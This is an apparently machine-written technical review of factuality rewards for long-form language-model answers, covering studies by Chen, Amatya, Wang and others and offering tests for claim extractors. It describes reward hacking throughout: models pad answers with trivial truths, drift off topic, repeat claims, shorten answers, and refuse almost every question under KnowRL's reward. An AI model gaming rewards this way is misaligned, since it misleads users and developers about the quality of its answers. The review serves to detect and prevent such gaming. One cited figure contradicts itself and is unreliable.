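Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment, using Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. In the first stage, which was supervised, the model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and learned to imitate the answer with the highest factual precision for each question. The researchers then trained it online on about 4,000 more questions.

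The online reward had up to three terms: smoothed precision, the detail term, and a bonus of 0.1 when the original Llama model judged the new answer better than its own. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the untrained model's.

| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
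|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| Precision, detail (0.01) and relevance | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| Precision, detail (0.1) and relevance | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Every version raised precision by more than 20 points and increased the number of supported claims. Precision with detail gave the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but GPT-4o rated the resulting answers lowest. Chen and colleagues read those answers and found that the trained model had inflated both measures with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

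The claim counts fit that explanation. Adding the detail term brought 8.3 more supported claims per answer and 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 95 per cent of the net addition was supported, compared with 75 per cent of the precision-only model's claims. Claims supported that often are unlikely to be specific facts about obscure subjects. When the reward also included relevance, raising the detail weight from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported and 6.2 unsupported claims. About 71 per cent of these were supported, roughly the same as for the rest of the answer, so they look more like ordinary claims than padding.

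The detail term had a surprisingly large effect for its size. At a weight of 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only 0.0024 to the reward, while the accompanying rise in precision adds about twenty times as much. Precision alone already rewarded this style of writing, and the detail term may only have helped the model find it. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since the comparison doesn't include repeated runs with the same reward.

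The relevance bonus brought the win rate back above 50 per cent with little loss of precision. The win rate is not a fully independent test of the bonus, because both measure whether a language model prefers the new answer to the original model's. Chen and colleagues used a different judge for each, which reduces this problem, but they didn't count irrelevant claims directly.

Results on one set of questions suggest that the model still made some general statements. On Factory, a set of questions chosen to be hard for leading models, training with precision and relevance raised precision from 22.2 to 54.8 per cent and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2. The model probably didn't learn that many new facts about difficult subjects from the training questions. It may have become better at recalling what it knew, or written more about things that are easy to get right. Its win rate on Factory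 was 47.1 per cent, the lowest of the six sets.

Offline training produced a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues also trained the model with DPO, using pairs of answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths. Precision reached 67.8 per cent, almost the same as with the online reward that included relevance, but the win rate was only 37.8 per cent. Matching the lengths kept the model from simply writing less, but did not keep the answers relevant.

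No human checked the facts in these answers. Chen and colleagues used different language models in testing than in training to extract and verify claims, so the model can't have exploited only the quirks of one verifier. But training and testing both used VeriScore's procedure, which gives credit for general truths.

### An independent test

Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with five published methods, including the one from Chen and colleagues. FLAME and FactAlign learn offline from answers that a program has scored claim by claim. KnowRL and FAITH use online rewards designed for short questions with known answers. Amatya and colleagues then used VeriScore to score long answers from all five trained models on 490 requests for biographies and 248 general factual questions.

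Only two gains over the untrained model were statistically significant. With the reward from Chen and colleagues, precision went from 35.1 to 34.2 per cent on biographies and from 61.8 to 62.4 per cent on the general questions. After a filter removed irrelevant claims, the same model's F1@20 on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342, which was significant, but the gain was not significant when K was 23 instead of 20. The other significant gain was in filtered precision for FAITH, whose biographies were usually about three words long.

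This is weak evidence against the original result because the two training runs were so different. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number. They also trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. In the first run, the model barely learned to raise its reward, so the run can't establish what models learn from that reward. The average reward rose from 0.704 to 0.718, while individual batches varied by as much as 0.9.

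The supervised stage may also matter more than published comparisons suggest. When Amatya and colleagues scored each method after its supervised stage and again after full training, precision and F1@K on long answers changed by less than three points, and none of the differences was significant. Anyone who compares only the untrained and final models could credit the reward with changes that came from imitating examples.

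#### Whether training creates filler

Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question. For all the models that wrote long answers, removing the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the general questions. They also found that Chen and colleagues' reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. The reward's relevance term did little to offset this, contributing about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

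They describe this as reward hacking. But the untrained model had never seen the reward, and its answers contained nearly as much filler:

| Model | Biographies: supported claims, before → after filter | Share removed | General questions: supported claims, before → after filter | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 → 10.6 | 12% | 19.9 → 15.9 | 20% |
| FLAME | 10.6 → 9.7 | 8% | 18.2 → 14.5 | 20% |
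| FactAlign | 11.7 → 10.4 | 11% | 18.1 → 14.4 | 20% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 → 10.0 | 12% | 20.8 → 16.9 | 19% |
| Reward from Chen and colleagues | 10.1 → 9.0 | 11% | 17.6 → 13.2 | 25% |

On biographies, training with the reward from Chen and colleagues barely changed the share of filler. On the general questions, the share rose from a fifth to a quarter, which could be an early sign that the model was learning to add filler, or just noise. These results show that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training created it.

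The filter also often removes claims it should keep. Two people checked a sample of its decisions, and where they agreed, the filter was correct for 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed. The true amount of filler is therefore probably well below what the table shows, for both the untrained model and the trained ones.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is better evidence on whether training creates filler, because their models learned to raise the reward and the win rate changed a lot. Counting irrelevant claims before and after their longer training would answer the question more directly.

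### Adding general truths

A general truth, such as "She made contributions to her field" in a biography of Lindqvist, is on topic but tells the reader very little. The model is almost certain to get such a sentence right, so by the marginal conditions for precision, adding it nearly always raises the reward.

A second team, Chen, Asai and colleagues, saw a model move in this direction when they trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward. They report that models could raise this reward by adding irrelevant facts or by replacing informative details with "high-level, trivially true statements". In their example, the model trained with the binary reward they proposed for whole answers gives structured, detailed advice, while the VeriScore-trained model's answer stays superficial.

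The team illustrates the change with examples but doesn't count how many answers became more general. The quality scores are indirect evidence for the change. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, training with VeriScore lowered the model's score from 18.7 to 14.9, while training with the binary reward lowered it only to 17.9. The team also stopped VeriScore training after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to keep other abilities from getting worse. The smaller Qwen3-4B's ArenaHard score fell only from 12.6 to 11.7, so the effect may depend on the model.

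Neither team's models wrote anything as empty as the "Adil Rami can move" biographies, which came from models trained to imitate such text. The general truths that models write when trained on a reward are more plausible, so they are harder for a filter such as Core to catch.

### Drifting off topic

In an early run, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then offered to explain immigration law instead, and gave a long series of correct facts about it.

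The smoothed reward makes this a good strategy. An answer with one true claim about Wildes and 24 about the law would score 25/26, or 0.96. Stopping after the first sentence would score 1/2, or 0.50. Even if only the short answer earned the relevance bonus, the long one would still score higher, 0.96 to 0.60.

Amatya and colleagues found the same behaviour in their own run without the relevance term. These are five of its answers to requests for a biography:

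| Person requested | What the answer described | Smoothed precision |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, garden designer | What garden designers do | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his first name and surname | 0.75 |
| Kubota Beisen | Japanese art of the period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The singer Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

Biographies that tried to describe the right person earned an average reward of only about 0.3 under the same formula, less than half of what these answers earned. Most of these answers admitted that the model didn't know the person. A plain "I don't know" contains no claims, so its smoothed precision is 0, and it would earn only 0.1 even with the relevance bonus. The reward is therefore most likely to encourage off-topic writing when the model knows least about the subject.

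A larger bonus would help, but it would need to be 0.93, nearly as much as the maximum for precision, for an honest refusal to score as well as the answer about garden designers. *Think Through Uncertainty* takes a safer approach by replacing the whole reward with −1 when an answer fails a relevance check. A developer could also give honest refusals a small separate reward, though this can make a model refuse too often.

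These are selected cases, and Amatya and colleagues don't report how often the model changed the subject. They also don't show what the untrained model wrote about the same five people. It may already have tended to offer related information when it lacked an answer, in which case the reward would only have had to strengthen that tendency.

### Saying less

Chen and colleagues warn that optimising for precision alone leads to much shorter and less detailed answers, because one correct fact is easier to write than fifty. However, their precision-only model made more supported claims than the untrained one, probably because the smoothing lowers the score of very short answers.

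The model's answers got shorter even without a reward. After the supervised stage, in which the model imitated the most precise of its ten answers, precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent and supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The most precise answer in a group tends to be short, so selecting for precision also selects for brevity.

#### Rewarding support without rewarding content

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of models learning to say less. They trained two models on 4,000 requests, half of which came with documents to draw on. Their basic reward was 1 if a language model found every factual sentence in the answer supported, and 0 otherwise.

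To measure what the answers left out, they had two language models list the key points that a good answer to each question should contain. A third model merged the lists and marked each point as required or optional. Coverage is then:

- 0.8 × (required points covered / all required points), until the answer covers every required point
- after that, 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / all optional points)

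An answer with three of four required points scores 0.6, no matter how many optional points it includes. Wang and colleagues compared five rewards built from support, coverage, and the detail and relevance terms that Chen and colleagues had used. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Answers fully supported | Coverage | Factual sentences | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
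| None (untrained) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.208 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.108 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.206 |
| Support and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.180 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.292 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.376 |

Training on the support-only reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the model wrote fewer factual sentences and covered less of what the questions asked for. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. Rewarding support, coverage and relevance together improved on the untrained model on every measure, but raised support much less than the support-only reward did.

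The support-only reward's effect on coverage is less clear than the averages make it look. About 70 per cent of the average fall comes from one of the four test sets, biographies written without any source. Coverage on that set fell from 0.39 to about 0.04 under every reward, including the one for coverage alone, so the choice of reward can't be the main cause there. On the other three sets, support-only training lowered average coverage from 0.48 to 0.43.

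The second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason like its larger R1, gives stronger evidence. Its coverage was 0.364 before training on these rewards. Coverage fell with both the support-only reward and the version that added detail and relevance, to 0.163 with one and 0.223 with the other. The paper's main results and its breakdown by test set assign these figures in opposite ways, so it is unclear which reward produced which. With both rewards, the number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to fewer than 9, so the detail term was too weak to keep the answers full. At its weight of 0.1, going from 9 to 19 supported sentences adds 0.07 to the reward, while a single unsupported sentence lowers it by a full point.

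Adding coverage to the reward worked much better for this model. Coverage rose to 0.457, and about half its answers were fully supported, the same as under the two rewards without coverage.

In early support-only runs, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, so the published results come from training that already discouraged the simplest form of this shortcut.

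The study offers only indirect evidence about splitting answers into claims, because the judge labelled whole sentences rather than extracted claims. A sentence with one false detail failed completely, as a large claim would, and the all-or-nothing formula made the penalty even stricter. A reward that averages over small claims would put less pressure on a model to leave things out. The coverage results also favour rewards that included coverage, because Wang and colleagues produced the key points for training and testing in the same way.

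#### Refusals and one-word answers

KnowRL shows how strongly a reward for refusals can encourage this shortcut. For short questions, its reward includes +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected value of 3p − 1, so refusing is better whenever p is below two thirds, as it nearly always is on hard questions.

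In the first four runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing at least 97 per cent of the time. A fifth run used the same reward but combined a supervised stage with a lower learning rate, and its refusal rate stayed near 0.2 per cent. The reward formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model learns a shortcut.

The released version of KnowRL often refuses to answer. On 500 short questions, refusals rose from 10 to 93 per cent and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Its published accuracy still went up because the measure excludes refusals.

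Very short answers can also come from the training examples. The untrained model's biographies averaged 274 words. They averaged three words after FAITH's supervised stage, in which the model imitates brief answers to quiz-like questions, and still averaged three words after the reward stage.

#### The same rewards can make models say more

*Only Say What You Know* found that factuality rewards made some models' answers longer, although *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* and the studies above might suggest that these rewards usually shorten answers. In *Only Say What You Know*, the continuous VeriScore reward and the binary reward gave nearly equal overall F1@K scores, but precision and recall show where the changes came from. The table gives percentages averaged over five sets of questions.

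| Model | Precision: before | Continuous | Binary | Recall: before | Continuous | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |

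Both Llama models made many more supported claims after training, but their claims were no more likely to be right. On the hard Factory questions, the larger Llama model's precision fell from 58.9 to about 50 per cent with either reward, while its recall rose from 59.8 to more than 82 per cent. This change raises F1@K, though a reader who wants fewer errors might not consider it an improvement. Recall here depends only on the number of supported claims, so it doesn't measure whether the additional claims were useful facts or padding.

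The longer answers under the binary reward are surprising, because adding a claim can never raise the chance that a whole answer is free of errors. Something other than the reward may have lengthened them. The Llama models needed an extra supervised stage to learn to reason before answering, and its examples may have been more detailed than the models' usual answers.

*Only Say What You Know* also proposes a method that uses claim verdicts without turning them into a reward. A program splits each step of a model's reasoning into claims and marks the step as reliable if enough of its claims are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that depended on unreliable steps. The model learns to imitate the results, including the reliability marks. The method worked best when the threshold for a reliable step was 40 to 50 per cent of its claims.

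For Llama-3.1-8B, this method raised precision to 70.4 per cent with recall at 79.0, a better balance than either reward achieved. For Qwen3-8B, precision rose by more than ten points and recall fell by about six. The main stage of the method doesn't reward the model for new answers, so the model can't discover which phrasings score well. The extractor still affects which steps pass the threshold, but its quirks can't build up over repeated rounds of training in the same way.

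### Repeating

None of these studies shows a model learning to repeat facts because a factuality reward for long answers rewarded repetition, even though the way the reward is calculated makes repetition look like the easiest shortcut. The best evidence that training can produce repetition comes from a different task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to critique other models' answers and rewarding critiques that match those written by people.

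When the reward measured only recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers switched to an F1 score, which also measures precision and so should discourage this. After extended training, the model began repeating the same critique. Its answers became extremely long, and its reward for matching human critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right final judgement fell. The researchers then changed the instructions for the language model that compared the critiques, so that it would check for repeated arguments first.

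F1@K has the same weakness if nothing removes duplicates. The problem appeared only late in training, so a short experiment such as the 400-step run by Amatya and colleagues could easily miss it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* describes a closer parallel in a reward for factual reasoning, although its models added empty sentences more than exact repeats.

In the one direct count for long factual answers, however, repetition fell after training. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small Google model, Gemma 2B, with FactAlign, which labels an answer as good when its F1@100 is above the model's own average. The share of answers that repeated some sentence at least three times fell from 33 to 19 per cent. The average answer also became shorter, from 705 to 593 words, but the number of claims per hundred words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100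 fell from 0.428 to 0.401.

Training didn't raise the score, so this run can't show what a model would do after learning to exploit F1@100. Counting identical sentences also misses paraphrases. In another FactAlign answer, about the activist Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore gave separate credit for "was a community leader" and "was an community leader". The model may have written the statement twice, or the extractor may have produced both claims from one sentence.

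## Testing a claim extractor before training on it

A developer can look for these weaknesses before training, using a few hundred answers the untrained model has already written. The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort. Each should use the same extractor, search and verifier as training, because an extractor that suits one verifier may not suit another. When Magomere and colleagues paired their trained splitter with a second verifier, macro-F1 hardly changed on single sentences from ChatGPT (81.7 before, 79.9 after), but it fell from 59.2 to 18.7 on long Bing Chat answers.

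### Score the same answers twice

Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A language model's output can vary from run to run, so the extractor may split a sentence differently the second time or leave out a borderline statement.

Noise in the scores can be mistaken for a gain from training. When Amatya and colleagues used SAFE to evaluate one model twice on 64 prompts, its F1@100 differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 5.0. They first estimated that training had improved FactAlign's released model by 2.7 points, which falls within that interval. They then scored the trained and untrained models on the same 190 prompts in the same session. The gain was still 2.7 points, this time with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 4.2. Scoring answers in the same session removes differences between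 sessions, though each score still contains some randomness.

How much noise a reward can tolerate depends on how much the answers really differ. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a family of models that Thomson Reuters trained for legal, tax and news work, and they include a test for this. They collect several answers to each prompt and score every answer several times. Write G for the variance of single scores among answers to the same prompt, and J for the variance of repeated scores of the same answer. Then:

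signal-to-noise ratio = √(G/J − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 because G includes the noise as well as the real differences among answers. If the standard deviation is 0.10 among answers and 0.08 among repeated scores of one answer, then G is 0.0100, J is 0.0064, and the ratio is 0.75. The noise is therefore larger than the differences the model is supposed to learn from.

Chen, Parker and colleagues found that this ratio helped predict whether a reward would rise during training. They use it to reject noisy rewards but don't try to maximise it. A perfectly consistent score can still be wrong, for example if the extractor gives credit for every repeated claim in every run.

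They designed the test for language models that grade answers directly. With a claim-based reward, a developer can rerun the whole process to measure the total noise, then rerun only the verifier on a saved list of claims to measure how much of the noise comes from the verifier. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) did something similar for a program that checks veterinary answers against the excerpts they cite, running each verifier five times. Verdicts were fairly inconsistent with open mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, but stable with Google's open Gemma 4 31B and all the proprietary models.

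### Read the claims and check the verdicts

Counting the claims per answer can reveal simple bugs. Before the text reached the fact checker, a formatting error in KnowRL's released code removed the tag that marks the start of the model's reasoning. The number of extracted facts fell from 11.8 to 5.3 per answer, and two fifths of the answers had none. Training still ran, so the error would have been easy to miss.

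Other problems appear only when someone reads the claims. VeriScore extracted bare song titles, including "One Moment More", as claims from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and labelled them supported. Such faults are probably among the easiest to spot.

The annotators who found 24 non-claims among 300 VeriScore claims for Amatya and colleagues also checked VeriScore's verdicts. Their results don't give VeriScore's overall error rate, because the sample deliberately included similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims. It had 50 claims from each of six models, with at most one from any answer. The annotators saw the prompt, the original sentence with its neighbours, and up to ten search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They had to judge from the evidence alone and accept a claim only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it. For biographies, they also judged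 the claims against Wikipedia passages.

The table covers the claims on which both annotators agreed.

| Evidence | Accepted claims that the annotators confirmed | Rejected claims that the annotators confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 97% | 65% |
| Wikipedia article | 76% | 78% |

With web search, VeriScore rarely accepted an unsupported claim, but about a third of its rejections were wrong. Amatya and colleagues conclude that its precision scores are, if anything, too low. To see how large the effect could be, take the untrained model's precision of 0.35 on biographies and apply the two rates to it:

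0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.57

On these figures, the evidence supported 57 per cent of the claims, and VeriScore accepted only about three in five of the supported claims. This is a rough estimate, because the rates come from a balanced sample and leave out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which made up 22 per cent of those both had judged.

False rejections also affect what a model learns. In the reward formulas, q is the chance that the verifier accepts a claim, so it can be below 1 even for a claim that is certainly true. If the verifier accepts only 60% of the true claims of some kind, q is 0.6 for those claims, and a model whose precision is already above 0.6 gains by leaving them out. False rejections spread evenly over all true claims would mostly weaken the training signal, but if they were concentrated on dates or little-known people, for example, they would teach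 the model to avoid those subjects. A developer should therefore sort false rejections by type as well as count them.

With Wikipedia as the evidence, some supported claims were rejected, and about a quarter of the accepted claims lacked support. An audit using one source of evidence is therefore a poor guide to the errors that occur with another.

### Vary the scoring conventions

The same verdicts can give different scores depending on how the formula treats special cases, such as empty claim lists. In the most extreme example, the precision of the model with one-word answers rose more than sevenfold when Amatya and colleagues left out empty lists. Leaving them out matters much less for models that give long answers.

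In training, the developer also has to decide what an empty answer earns. Suppose three answers score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and a fourth contains no claims. These are the GRPO advantages, without dividing by the spread of scores:

| Treatment of the empty answer | Advantages of the other three | Advantage of the empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | +0.05, +0.15, +0.25 | −0.45 |
| Score of 1 | −0.20, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.30 |
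| Left out of the group | −0.10, 0.00, +0.10 | none |

If an answer with no claims gets a score of 1, the model learns to say nothing checkable. A score of 0 prevents this, but it encourages all three of the other answers, including the worst, and gives an honest refusal the same score as an answer in which every claim failed. Leaving the empty answer out keeps the comparison among the other three fair but doesn't discourage empty answers.

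The target K in F1@K has a smaller effect. Amatya and colleagues set K to the median number of claims from each of five sets of models. For biographies, K ranged from 5, in a set that included five versions of the one-word model, to 29, for a single model scored alone. Over that range, the untrained model's F1 fell from 0.442 to 0.331 for the same answers. The six models ranked in the same order at every K, so the main problem is that scores can't be compared between studies that used different values. The choice of K can still affect whether a small gain is significant, so a developer should fix K before scoring any trained model.

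Changing the source of evidence had about twice the effect of varying K over its whole range. On biographies, the untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 with web search to 0.140 with Wikipedia, and the verdicts from the two sources matched on only 73 per cent of its claims. The switch also moved two trained models from below the untrained model to above it. A developer with limited time would do better to study the evidence than to tune K.

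### Measure the quality of the claims

Checking verdicts doesn't reveal what the extractor left out, so someone also has to compare the list of claims with the original text. Magomere and colleagues split 25 answers with four methods, which gave 429 sentences to grade. Three co-authors graded the results without knowing which method produced each list. They marked each claim for verifiability, coherence and clarity, and each sentence's list for completeness and uniqueness. All three gave the same mark in 74 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the criterion, and a majority vote settled the rest.

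The FActScore prompt produced lists about as complete as those from the best methods, but they scored close to zero for uniqueness. The claims overlapped heavily, and some were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Hiding the method's name from annotators reduces bias, though they could probably recognise FActScore's lists by their length.

A developer who copies this grading sheet should also check that each claim follows from the sentence, which Magomere and colleagues include in their definition of a good split. Huang describes how an extractor could break this rule by correcting a mistake. If an answer gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty and the extractor writes the right one, the claim passes and the answer gets credit for a fact it got wrong. This could happen because the extractor is a language model, and its training data may include the right date.

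#### Automatic measures

Reading claims is slow, so Huang proposes two automatic measures alongside completeness: correctness, the share of claims that follow from the text, and semantic entropy, which measures repetition. To compute it, a small entailment model puts claims in the same group if one implies another. If P(C) is the share of claims in group C:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

Four unrelated claims have an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms. Adding four paraphrases of one of them lowers the entropy to 1.07, as intended. But adding one paraphrase of each claim instead leaves it at 1.39, because each group still holds a quarter of the claims. Dividing the number of groups by the number of claims avoids this problem, because the result falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases.

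Like DecompScore, semantic entropy tends to favour longer lists. In Huang's tests, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an entropy of 2.62, compared with 0.32 for the much larger Qwen3-32B. Yet only 11 per cent of the Llama model's claims followed from the text, compared with 95 per cent of Qwen's. None of these measures is therefore enough on its own to judge an extractor.

The entailment model matters too. Huang's own model was much less accurate on general tests than on data like its training data, scoring 83 per cent on one general test, SNLI. MiniLM, a small existing model, scored between 92 and 95 per cent on SNLI, MultiNLI and Huang's test data. MiniLM had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, which helps explain the difference, but it still looks like the safer choice for varied text.

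High scores on these measures don't guarantee more accurate verdicts. About 99 per cent of the claims from Huang's trained splitter followed from the text, but all seven verifiers in a later test were less accurate with its claims than with the unsplit text. The best verifier's accuracy fell from 74.7 to 72.4 per cent. Huang suggests this happened because one rejected claim made the whole text fail in that test. An average such as factual precision would be less affected.

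#### When most faults hardly change the score

Kartáč and colleagues provide the best evidence that extraction faults may not matter much. Their program divides a veterinary answer into segments, usually about one sentence long, and splits each segment into claims. It then scores how well the cited excerpts support the claims, giving more weight to claims that could harm an animal if wrong.

The researchers read the lists of claims from 120 segments and found faults in 11, or 9 per cent. Five lists changed the meaning slightly, three left claims that needed further splitting, two contained unclear references, and one contained uninformative claims. The researchers corrected the 11 lists by hand and scored them again. The scores changed by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or only 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments.

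That is reassuring for evaluation, but the individual changes matter more for training. Four of the 11 scores stayed the same after correction. Five of the other seven fell, including one from 1.000 to 0.733 and another from 0.469 to 0.331, so the faults had raised scores more often than they had lowered them.

These answers also came from models that had never trained on this score, so nothing had encouraged them to use wording that the extractor mishandles. Suppose eight answers to a prompt are equally good and should all score 0.70, but one scores 0.80 because the extractor mishandles a phrase in it. The average error is only 0.0125. But GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +0.0875 and the others −0.0125 each, so the model can learn nothing from this group except to exploit the fault. If GRPO also divides by the spread of scores, an error of 0.01 in a group like this produces the same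 advantages as an error of 0.10.

The most useful faults to study are therefore those that raise a score and that a model could reproduce. One veterinary answer said that old age combined with a brain lesion increased the risk of early death. The extractor listed that claim but also listed each factor as a risk by itself. If the evidence supported all three claims, a model could raise its score by writing about combinations. Unclear references seem harder to exploit because they are more likely to make a true claim fail.

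### Edit answers without changing their content

One way to test a claim extractor is to edit an answer so that a reader learns nothing new, then score both versions. This is more systematic than reading the extractor's output, which finds only the faults that someone happens to notice. Jiang and colleagues did part of this test when they added uninformative sentences to biographies. The same test works for repeating, splitting, merging and rephrasing sentences.

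The table shows factual precision scores for five edits to the Lindqvist answer, which gets the birth year and the reason for the medal wrong. All three extractors drop questions and opinions. One lists every small piece of information, another makes one claim from each main clause, and the third lists small claims but removes paraphrases.

| Edit | Small claims | Large claims | Small claims, paraphrases removed |
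|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| **Repeat:** add "She was a Swedish chemist" at the end | 8/10 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| **Split:** "She was born in Uppsala. She was born in 1871." | 6/8 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| **Merge:** "Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist and scientist" | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| **Rephrase:** "Did she not win the Linnaeus Medal in 1902 for her work on glass?" | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
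| **Pad:** add "She contributed to her field" | 7/9 = 0.78 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 7/9 = 0.78 |

An ideal extractor would give the same score in every row of its column. With large claims, every edit changes the score, and merging lowers it. A fall matters as much as a rise, because here it would teach the model to write short, separate sentences. With small claims, splitting and merging don't change the score, and if paraphrases are removed, neither does repetition. But no extractor in the table handles the rhetorical question or the padding, so the developer would need a rule for questions and a filter for trivial claims.

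When scores are noisy, one edited answer isn't enough to show whether an edit changes the score. If repeated scores of the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.08, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.11, which would hide a real shift of 0.03. Averaging the differences over 100 answers with the same kind of edit reduces the standard error to about 0.011, which is small enough to detect that shift. The average should use signed differences, so that random errors cancel out while a consistent bias remains. The largest individual changes are still worth reading, because a model may be able to learn a pattern that affects only a few answers.

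The test also needs edits that *should* change the score, because a reward that gave every answer 0.5 would pass all the edits that shouldn't. Correcting Lindqvist's birth year should raise precision (to 7/8 when the answer is split into small claims), and changing her birthplace to Stockholm should lower it. If rewording a true sentence moves the score as much as correcting a false one, the reward isn't ready for training.

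Each version should be scored with the complete reward, including any terms for length, detail or relevance, because a change in one term may offset a change in another. A language model can write most of the edits, but a person should check a sample of them, since a careless paraphrase can add or remove a fact.

### Keep the scorer fast and consistent

A reward that passes these tests still has to be fast enough to use. Chen and colleagues used 4,000 training questions, and scoring four answers to each, one after another, would take about 22 days with the original VeriScore. Their parallel version sends all the sentences to the extractor together instead of one at a time. It takes five seconds per answer, so the same job would take about 22 hours.

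Running the same steps in parallel shouldn't affect the claims much, but other ways of saving time can. When Kartáč and colleagues combined fact checking and harm scoring in one prompt, the correlation between the program's verdicts and those of veterinary experts fell from 0.790 to 0.768 with one model and from 0.730 to 0.720 with another. Chen, Parker and colleagues check several claims in one call, but they first test different batch sizes because larger batches can make the grading less clear. VeriFastScore and FaStFact are faster than the usual step-by-step checkers, but a developer who switches to either should repeat the tests because it may choose different claims.

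Extracting the claims once and using them for several rewards also saves work. *Thomson*'s training system extracts claims from each answer before scoring it, then uses the same list to judge both relevance and factual support. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, uses one list of claims to check whether citations are valid and whether the cited text supports each claim. Sharing a list also means that the rewards judge the same statements, but they then share the extractor's mistakes. If the list contains a true, relevant claim three times, the repeats can raise both the relevance score and the factuality score, so neither reward offsets the other's error.

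For the same reason, the final evaluation should use a different extractor from the one in training. Switching to another version of VeriScore, as Chen and colleagues did, is only a partial test, because both versions count repeated or trivial statements toward the score. An extractor with a different claim size and its own filter for duplicates would be a stronger test. Its scores may be higher or lower overall, so the evaluation should compare the *gains* from training. If the gain is large with the training extractor and disappears with the other, the model has probably learned the training extractor's quirks.

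Testing should continue during training because the model's writing changes, sometimes quickly. During training of the smaller *Thomson* model, the share of claims without a usable citation fell from about 13 per cent to 1 per cent, mostly in the first half of the run. Chen, Parker and colleagues attribute this to an easy fix, since the model only had to add citations to paragraphs that lacked them. The share of claims that the cited text fully supported rose more slowly, from 47 to 65 per cent. A developer can save answers at regular intervals, apply the same five edits to them, and stop the run if the score begins to change.
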